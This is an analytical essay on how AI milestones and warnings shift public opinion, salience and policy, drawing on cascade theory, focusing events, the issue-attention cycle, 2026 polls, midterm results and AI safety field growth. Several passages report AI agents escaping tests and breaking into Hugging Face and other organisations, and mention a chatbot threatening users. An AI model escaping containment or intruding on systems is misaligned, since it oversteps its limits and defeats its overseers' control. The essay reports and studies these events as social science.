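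A joint statement lets people reveal their views without anyone having to go first. The organisers can collect signatures privately and publish them all at once. The names on the May 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI appeared together. Someone who would speak only if fifty others did can sign once the organisers have shown her fifty names.

### Cascades in hindsight

Researchers rarely observe anyone's threshold because, as Granovetter acknowledges, it is hard to measure how someone would react to a situation before it arises. If they instead infer thresholds from the order in which people acted, they only redescribe what happened. The tenth person to join may not have needed nine others to go first, and may simply have arrived late.

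A better test predicts the behaviour of people who weren't used to build the model. Granovetter describes one by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Granovetter warns that nobody could have measured some of the circumstances before the period the records cover, so the predictions relied partly on hindsight. A similar test for AI would need a record of when each person spoke out and facts about them from before they did.

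Without such data, the theory is too easy to apply. Cascade explanations became popular after the Arab Spring, and Slee (2012) criticised them in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. If a tiny, invisible difference in thresholds can decide whether a revolution happens, anyone can explain either outcome by supposing the thresholds that would have produced it. A convincing account must also explain why most small disturbances don't start cascades. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's theory can explain this, and to study what makes cascades more or less likely.

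Many people may also act at once without influencing one another. Granovetter cites the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, mostly because of the rain and not because others do. If ten thousand people become alarmed about AI on the same day, they may have read the same news story. A cascade should produce other evidence, such as people who had known the facts for months but became alarmed only after someone they respected did, or a weaker reaction among people who heard the news but not how others responded. A claim that a cascade took place in 2026 needs evidence of this kind, because either a cascade or a shared response to news could cause a steep rise in concern.

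### Focusing events and policy windows

Public alarm does not become policy on its own. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams of activity that usually run separately. In one, problems compete for officials' attention. In another, specialists develop possible policy solutions. The third is politics, which includes who is in power, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens and advocates have a chance to get their proposal adopted. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain that Kingdon thought statistics about a problem often weren't enough to get it noticed. It usually needed a push from what he called a focusing event, such as a disaster.

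Thomas Birkland, one of DeLeo's co-authors, later defined "focusing event" more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract.

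ChatGPT's release fits this definition poorly. It was sudden and widely known, but it did little immediate harm and had no particular victims. An AI system that escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's computers would fit much better. So a milestone can make people aware of AI without giving legislators anything specific to respond to.

Most evidence of AI progress comes as statistics, which makes it more like evidence of an epidemic than of an explosion. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it was not confined to one area, and the harm built up over a long time. But they don't treat the distinction as sharp, because during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, cases rose so fast that the figures had much the same political effect as a sudden disaster. Measurements of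 AI ability that double every few months might have the same effect if officials follow and believe them.

Most disasters attract attention without changing policy. Birkland contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident ten years earlier. The spill did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-cleanup laws. Three Mile Island's effects were intangible, opinion on nuclear power was already polarised, and the results were less concrete. An AI accident could easily resemble Three Mile Island, since harm such as a stolen password isn't visible.

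DeLeo and colleagues cite research that single events tend not to open policy windows, which usually open after people have accumulated experience of a problem. Severe or sudden events are more likely to bring change, sudden ones partly because officials can blame bad luck instead of their own failures. On bitterly contested issues, more attention may only intensify the conflict. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the top of the agenda, but each side promotes its own account of the cause, and the law often stays the same. A new law does not prove that anyone learned from the event, because legislators often just give more money to existing programmes.

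### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, explained why alarm fades. He was writing when Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution, and he noticed that their attitudes had changed much faster than the environment. He thought that most domestic problems pass through five stages:

1. **Before discovery.** The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested.
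2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** After a dramatic series of events, or for some other reason, the public discovers the problem and is confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. **Counting the cost.** People gradually realise that a solution would require a great deal of money and real sacrifices, often because millions benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, but drivers like their cars.
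4. **Decline.** Some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue is reaching its own stage of alarm.
5. **Afterwards.** The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but more than it did before anyone discovered it.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) points out that economic conditions have been a perennial concern in Gallup's polls, while most other issues have come and gone. This fits Downs's view, since economic problems affect nearly everyone.

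Complaints about present-day AI fit this description well. An illustrator who loses her income is badly hurt, while many more people benefit from free images. Transformative AI fits less well because it would affect everyone, and each new milestone could start the cycle again. Downs also assumed that the public discovers a problem after the worst is over. AI systems become more powerful whether or not anyone is paying attention, so the public could have lost interest by the time the danger is greatest.

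### How far attention falls

Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea on the US federal government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They recorded 2,071 occasions when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area. Nearly every area had a clear peak. For example, two-thirds of the activity on the environment came in the 1970s, and none came before the 1960s.

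They then compared these peaks with responses to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, a decade later in four, and earlier only in welfare. Officials therefore usually acted during or after the public's alarm, but a comparison by decade is too crude to show that one caused the other.

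Activity also seemed to stay higher after a peak than it had been before. Peters and Hogwood put the average difference at 66% across five policy areas, which supports Downs's claim that attention doesn't return to its old level. But their own figures weaken this evidence. The five areas include education, which was most active in the last decade of the data, so there was no later decade to measure. They also left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was about as active in an average decade afterwards as it had been in the 1930s.

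Their study can't be used to measure how fast attention fades, because an issue may rise and fall several times within a decade. Downs wrote only that a problem stays prominent for "a short time", and DeLeo and colleagues that a policy window lasts as long as the public and the media focus on the disaster and the recovery. Neither statement is specific enough to estimate how many weeks or months attention to AI would last.

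The speed of the decline matters when researchers interpret polls. Suppose 2% of people name AI as the country's most important problem before an incident and 12% name it just afterwards. The share then falls towards a new floor of 4%, with the gap halving each month. It will be 8% after one month, 5% after three, and almost exactly 4% after a year. A pollster who returns after a month will find that the share has quadrupled from its level before the incident, while one who waits a year will measure the lasting change, which is a doubling.

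Institutions can make a rise in awareness last. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s to fight poverty, still existed when Downs wrote, though the public had become less concerned about poverty. An agency's staff want to keep their jobs and its clients want to keep their benefits, so the agency keeps raising the subject after voters lose interest. The *Exxon Valdez* spill likewise led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which remained in force after the spill had left the news. A wave of concern about AI that creates a regulator or a research institute would probably have more effect ten years later than a larger wave that creates no institution.

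Opinions may also outlast attention. Pew found that concern about AI in daily life among Americans over 30 rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 and had not fallen back by 2026. In Downs's cycle, it is mainly salience that fades, and people who have lost interest may become alarmed again more easily than people who never heard of the problem.

### If AGI were plain to see

All of this makes it risky to predict future attitudes from present ones. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* argues that when pollsters ask about AI, most people think of the systems they know, which mainly answer questions and have no lasting goals of their own. It also argues that many experts who dismiss the risk of extinction do so because they don't expect AGI soon enough to bother thinking about it. Both groups, the essay suggests, might change their minds very quickly once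 they could see a competent machine persistently pursuing its own goals.

The essay's main example is COVID-19. Within weeks, the public went from ignoring the disease to reorganising daily life around it. New evidence started the change, and a few very worried people sped it up by forcefully telling their friends to worry too. The essay suggests that something similar could happen if clumsy AI agents caused real damage while they were still too weak to be a serious threat, or if many people lost their jobs.

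The argument is convincing about whether people would believe in AGI. Suppose one person now gives it a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, and both then see evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if AGI exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should then be 99% sure and the second almost 100%, so their earlier disagreement no longer matters. But hardly anyone thought COVID-19 might be a good thing, whereas two people who agree that a machine is an AGI can still disagree about whether to welcome it. Today's polls may be a fair guide to who would take which side.

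Some early evidence also counts against a sudden change. The essay was written when AI systems did little beyond answering questions. By the summer of 2026 the best ones could do far more, yet concern among Americans over 30 had risen little since 2023. Most of these Americans had probably never watched such a system at work, so the essay's prediction hasn't been fully tested. It may not be until very late, if the first machine with all the qualities the essay describes is already dangerous.

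Clear evidence may not bring agreement either. A commenter on the essay notes that public belief in climate change fell as the evidence for it mounted, after the issue had become partisan. The same could happen with AI if one party campaigned on its dangers and the other championed the technology. People would then have a new reason to hide their doubts from their own side.

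## What did the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 change?

Americans were already turning against AI before July 2026, when they learned that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Polls show at most a small further shift in opinion after that summer's incidents and the warnings that followed. Attention to AI, especially in Congress, grew more than opinion shifted, but there is little sign that AI became the main concern of many voters.

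### The events of July to September

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and a few days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

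Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned in a viral post that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to coordinate on how fast they advanced. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

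These events came so close together that pollsters can't easily separate their effects.

### A decline that began earlier

In mid-March 2026, 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that this was 11 points more than in April 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points to 70% over the same period. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by phone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either rise.

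Jobs remained a common worry in the following months. In June, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI (London Mercury, *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*). In mid-September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Distrust of the government was also widespread before July. In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure that people used AI appropriately (CBS News, 2026).

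Public support for restraint predates the 2026 incidents. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of more than 4,400 adults a month earlier, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control and 47% said it was bad for humanity (Futurism, *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*). The large majorities for safety rules in autumn 2026 are therefore not evidence that the summer's incidents created that support.

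### Polls after the break-in

Four national polls from September and October give the best picture of opinion after the incidents. They are the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a CBS/YouGov poll (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), an AP-NORC poll (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

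| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Most would slow it, very few would stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
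| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Adults from a random-sample panel | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

Of these results, only the Reuters/Ipsos figure can be compared with a recent answer to the same question. The share who saw a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 4 points. The rise may also be part of the older trend. Quinnipiac's figure had been climbing by about a point a month, which would account for one of the three points. The August poll also came after the July break-in, so it doesn't show what people thought before then.

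Question wording probably explains much of the difference between 39% and 57%. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent high-quality surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI.

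People were less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Adults under 30 were the most likely to call it bad for society, at 65%.

Some signs suggest that the issue is becoming partisan. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. A year earlier, Gold reports, Democrats and Republicans had been almost equally likely to say they were more concerned than excited about AI. But the two polls asked different questions, and CBS News found that opinions in its September poll did not closely follow party. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

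### Fear of extinction

Questions about human survival bear more directly on transformative AI than questions about whether AI is good or bad. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. This was the lowest figure among the five dangers in the published results, well below hacking of secure computer systems (73%) and the loss of many jobs (65%). The summer's break-ins may have added to the fear of hacking, but their effect can't be measured without an earlier poll on the same question.

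A Politico poll gave similar results. According to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 20% of Americans saw a "significant" risk of extinction and 17% thought it "almost certain", for a total of 37%. Adding those who saw a "moderate" risk brings the total to 63%. A headline could therefore say that about a third of Americans fear extinction from AI, or nearly two-thirds, depending on whether its writer included the "moderate" answers.

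After Coxon's resignation, the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This level of concern may not be new. In May 2023, long before the incidents, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison can't rule out a real increase.

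Some people may have held the same opinion more firmly. Suppose someone answered "somewhat likely" in 2023 while thinking of a film, and again in 2026 while thinking of Hugging Face. The polls would show no change, though that person might now be much more willing to vote or donate because of that belief.

### Salience

Shor also reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. After that rise, he said, it ranked 22nd of 39 issues among voters' priorities, about level with crime. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Shor's comments and is very worried about AI, concluded that salience "for now remains low".

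The two statements can both be true because AI started so low. If an issue's score rises from 2 to 3 out of 100 over a year and then to 4 in a week, it has gained as much in that week as in the previous year, but hardly anyone puts it first.

Shor's comparison also suggests that Coxon's resignation and the reaction to it mattered more to voters than the July break-in itself. Salience rose at least as much in the week after he resigned as it had over the previous year, which included the break-in, several weeks of news about it, Anthropic's first disclosures, and many stories about jobs and electricity bills. This fits Grace's view of warnings from respected people. It is easier to understand a man who gives up his job because he is frightened than a technical report on what some software did.

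The break-in may still have made people more willing to believe Coxon, and Amodei's essay appeared at about the same time. thezvi calls the reaction a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had been hiding. As evidence, he cites Robert O'Callahan, who thought AI was already progressing too fast and left a Google team designing faster AI chips for that reason. He also cites interviews with current and former employees of AI companies by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the interviewees had already left, and thezvi says companies discourage current staff from speaking about the risk of extinction.

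O'Callahan gave the general pace of progress, not a new discovery, as his reason for resigning, which is some of the evidence one would expect from a cascade. But thousands of people work at these companies, and some resign every week for all sorts of reasons, so a few well-publicised departures don't show that many others were waiting for someone to go first.

The latest edition of Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, the first to ask about AI, also attracted attention in 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?* reports that two AI items ranked in the top ten. Of the roughly 1,200 respondents, 51.9% feared AI's effect on politics, the same share as feared another world war, and 49.7% feared its effect on the economy. Corrupt officials ranked first, at 61.1%. The survey measures worry rather than salience, and AI could hardly have appeared in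 earlier rankings because the researchers had not asked about it.

### The midterm elections

CNN's exit poll for the US midterm elections on 3 November asked voters for their top concern. *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (The Blaze, 2026) gives the results: the economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4% and crime 3%. These add up to 100%, so AI was evidently not one of the choices. A CBS News exit poll (2026) also asked voters to pick from a list. Such questions can't show how many people would have named AI if they could have.

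Other exit-poll questions did mention AI's infrastructure. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters told NBC that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% that they were a "major" factor. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives the same total, 56%, for "AI and data centers", so it isn't clear exactly what voters were asked. CBS News also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living.

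Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of concern about transformative AI. In August, at least three weeks after the July break-in, survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans to explain in their own words why they opposed having a data centre nearby. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life, and 10% the price of electricity or water, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The survey found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community, the same share Quinnipiac had found in March. The break-in therefore had no visible effect on opposition to data centres, the AI issue that later featured most prominently in the campaign.

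Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some were bans, while others only changed zoning or required approval for new sites. Still, few measures of any kind do so well in places as different as California, Kansas and North Dakota.

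Two political groups fought over AI regulation more directly. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, whose backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which adds that Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In June, before the break-in, it had also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a primary.

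Democrats won control of Congress, and some of their best-known winners, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had campaigned against data centres. But President Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls and about three-quarters of voters were unhappy with the country's direction, so Democrats would probably have done well anyway. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes, or people who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

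By election day, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 55%, but it had asked all adults, and about their own daily lives rather than society. AI's popularity may have kept falling at about the same pace through the summer and autumn.

### Congress and the White House

The incidents and warnings seem to have affected members of Congress more than the public. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came, "frantically asking" basic questions such as how much time was left. He thought it was the first time they had asked them.

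Soon afterwards a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" that lasted about two and a half hours. The witnesses included Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and of Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems. According to an observer who writes as Tenobrus, whose account thezvi reproduces, the senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face case, and all of them wanted new laws and stricter liability for AI developers. One asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to build better AI systems. Tenobrus was delighted by the hearing but acknowledged that it involved only a small part of Congress. Senators who choose to attend such a hearing are also likely to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

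California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

Trump took the opposite side, calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and arguing that a slowdown would help China. In late September he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. He told people who objected to data centres that they could live in "squalor" without them. The House of Representatives, which his party then controlled, was in recess until November, so it could not have passed a law quickly even if most members had wanted one.

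The public agreed with Trump more about China than about AI in general. In the CBS News poll, most people thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, though most also wanted to slow development down. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of other countries first. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Boston 25 News. But only 23% preferred the Democrats on the issue, while 39% trusted neither party.

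Some supporters of the industry also became more cautious. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that in September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future's network. After the election, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the results an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need to plant forests to supply the paper for subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

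### Had attention faded by December?

Three months after Coxon's resignation, AI was still in the news and before congressional committees. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an opinion piece published in The Contrarian in early December, describes the incoming Congress as eager to legislate. It also cites a Gallup finding that 47% of adults under 30 believed AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. But much of the news was about other matters, including Anthropic's recent initial public offering and committees' questioning of the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

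Opinion had therefore not recovered, but this is weak evidence that AI was still salient, because salience usually fades before opinion recovers. Without a December ranking to compare with Shor's, it is impossible to tell whether AI was still 22nd, had risen after the election or had fallen back. The new Congress's willingness to legislate was also untested, since it was not due to meet until January 2027.

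### Eight conditions for a warning shot

Some AI safety researchers have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot, such as the Hugging Face break-in, must meet to lead to effective action. They applied most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and left the escape of an AI system for later work. The verdicts in the table are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

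| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The event is likely to occur | Yes, it occurred |
| It comes early enough for people to respond | Probably, unless AI progress speeds up greatly within a year or two |
| It makes a strong impression | Weakly, because most people saw no harm from it |
| It happens suddenly | Partly: the attack took three days, but the news came out over weeks |
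| It surprises people | Partly: safety researchers had warned of such escapes, and films had shown them for decades |
| People blame AI for it | Mostly: OpenAI identified its own agents, though its testing was also at fault |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly: 55% would welcome a slowdown, but most also want to beat China |
| A suitable policy is ready, with influential supporters | Partly: there were several proposals but no agreement on one |

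The third condition was probably the hardest for this incident to meet. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a more sophisticated attack that few people outside the security field remember. Disruption to daily life seems to make a stronger impression than technical skill. Americans can notice a data centre's noise and its effect on their electricity bills, but they may never have heard of Hugging Face.

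The last condition matters because officials under pressure tend to adopt whatever is available. In late September a voluntary agreement was easier to produce than a law. Proposals at the time of the Senate hearing included whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting and legal liability for developers, but enacting them would have required a majority in Congress.

Almost any list of eight conditions makes success look unlikely. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time. But the chances aren't independent, since an event that shocks people is also more likely to turn them against AI. An event may also do some good without meeting every condition. The break-in met several of them only in part and was still followed by a Senate hearing, though Coxon's resignation may have done more to bring the hearing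 about.

### Disagreement about the warning

Critics of the idea of a "warning shot" say the term is a conclusion about an event rather than something anyone can observe. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person sees a narrow escape, and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated or that engineers can fix the fault. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. Some people found this alarming, but many thought it was funny because the chatbot could not carry out its threats.

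The Hugging Face agents broke into a company's computers, which made their behaviour harder to treat as a joke. People could still disagree about whether an escape during a test showed that AI systems were becoming uncontrollable or that companies should run their tests more carefully. According to Tenobrus, the senators did not accept careless testing as a full explanation, but Trump dismissed the warnings altogether.

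People may need to understand a danger before they can recognise a warning of it. One writer imagines an AI system that kills intensive care patients at many hospitals. At first one hospital suspects a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, the public has lost interest. There was no such delay after the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI identified its own agents within days. But Casar's case suggests that preparation matters. thezvi reports that reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Casar of the danger, which prepared him to respond when the break-in came.

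Others think accidents are useful mainly for their technical lessons. Investigators study air crashes so that engineers can prevent the next one, which doesn't require a frightened public. On this view, the break-in will have been useful if AI companies learn how their agents escaped, even if public opinion doesn't change. The comparison with air crashes is weaker if AI companies profit from moving fast and nobody can make them fix what investigators find.

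Even when people agree that an event was a warning, alarm may lead to poor policy or none. COVID-19 caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done little to prepare for another pandemic. People can also overreact. Some sceptics think that the chance of extinction from AI is tiny and that fear will delay useful technology, much as people object more to deaths caused by self-driving cars than to those caused by human drivers. The Contrarian's article, by a member of a research group that studies public communication, adds that describing AI as unstoppable makes people less likely to believe that laws could control it. Some of the gravest warnings may therefore discourage the response their authors want.

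The restrictions on data centres are so far the clearest policy result of public hostility to AI, though the hostility behind them mostly predated the July incidents. The restrictions may protect a town's water and keep down its electricity bills. Their effect on dangerous AI is much less certain, because companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

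## Do milestones bring people into AI safety work and campaigns?

The number of people working on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. In the week of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, the campaign group PauseAI signed up nearly seven times as many volunteers as it had been getting each week that summer. Milestones and warnings probably contributed to both increases, though safety work was already growing before ChatGPT and depends heavily on funding. Milestones have also drawn far more people and money into building AI.

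### How many people work on AI safety

AI safety began with a few people around the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The best headcounts come from two much later posts by a single author, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Their figures are full-time equivalents, so two people each working half-time count as one.

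| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other work, such as policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only the organisations its author had found. Readers pointed out that dozens were missing, and that a list from September could not include organisations founded later in 2025. Other writers had also put the field at about 300 people in 2022, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as far as one commenter could tell, at least one of them relied entirely on the AI Watch database, which another had also used.

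Small errors in the early figures greatly change the growth rates. If the 2022 count missed 100 people in policy and advocacy, that part of the field grew by 36% a year rather than 71%.

### Milestones or funding?

It is impossible to separate the effect of AlphaGo's milestone from that of new funding. The match took place in March 2016, the same year Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of AI a major priority. Elon Musk had already given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in January 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten a professional player.

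Research output grew quickly before ChatGPT. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a paper which found that researchers produced fewer than 20 preprints and forum posts on AI alignment in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022, an increase of over 80% a year. This overstates the growth in research because the Alignment Forum, which hosts the posts, opened only in 2018, and posts there increased much faster than preprints. GPT-3 came out between those years, but totals for 2017 and 2022 alone can't show whether it made any difference.

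There is better evidence that the field grew unusually fast after ChatGPT. AI safety had 400 people by 2022, so even if it started with one person in 2000, it had grown by an average of only 31% a year. It then grew by 40% a year. Most of the speed-up was in policy and advocacy, which makes sense if ChatGPT mainly made politicians want advice. But the long-run average may hide years of even faster growth shortly before the release.

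The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had funded a good deal of AI safety work, went bankrupt nineteen days before ChatGPT's release, so funding did not simply rise with public interest. The field's headcount still nearly tripled by 2025, which suggests that its growth didn't depend on one donor. But we can't tell whether growth stalled until other donors stepped in, because there is no headcount for 2023.

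Headcounts also change slowly, because someone who became worried in December 2022 might need a year or two of training before getting a job. According to Longterm Wiki, 37% of the people who took BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety course in 2022 later worked in the field full-time. They had applied before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have drawn them to the course, and some may already have been working in the field. Longterm Wiki also estimates that training programmes spend between $5,000 and $40,000 for each person who changes career. At that price, a donor with $1 million could bring 25 to 200 people into the field in a year without a dramatic breakthrough.

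### PauseAI's volunteers in 2026

Joining a campaign takes less time than changing career, so campaign sign-ups should respond faster to events. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, began in 2023 and is now a confederation of groups in 17 countries. The Guardian reported in October 2026 (reprinted in Formosa Deportiva) that volunteer sign-ups had doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

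These figures come from the group itself, which benefits from looking popular. They are also hard to compare with other claims about the same weeks. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in a few days. Both accounts could be right if most of those people only joined a mailing list or signed a petition.

The weekly figures exaggerate the difference between the two events. Before the break-in, PauseAI was getting about 50 volunteers a week. If it then got 100 a week for the roughly seven weeks until Coxon resigned, the break-in brought in about 350 extra people. The week of Coxon's resignation brought in about 580 more than the expected 100. On these assumptions, his resignation recruited less than twice as many people in its first week as the break-in had in seven, though it may have kept attracting people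 afterwards.

### Why the resignation recruited more people

Coxon's warning was easier to understand than a technical report, and it matched PauseAI's message much better than the break-in did. Someone alarmed by the break-in may simply want companies to improve their computer security, while someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within a few years has an obvious reason to join a group that wants to stop its development.

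Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that after Coxon's warning "suddenly the message clicks". In November, marchers in London also talked about superintelligence and extinction. One of them, Chris, 33, considered cyber security important but separate from the danger that had brought him there, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Reporters spoke to only a few marchers, so others may have come because of the hacking.

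PauseAI was also easy to find. *One year of PauseAI UK*, which Miller wrote before the break-in, explains that the group grows automatically when more people become worried about future AI, because of its name and its prominence in web searches. The group therefore puts little effort into making people worried and concentrates on organising those who already are. In the week of Coxon's warning, it held protests in Paris, London and Berlin, which gave newcomers an immediate reason to sign up.

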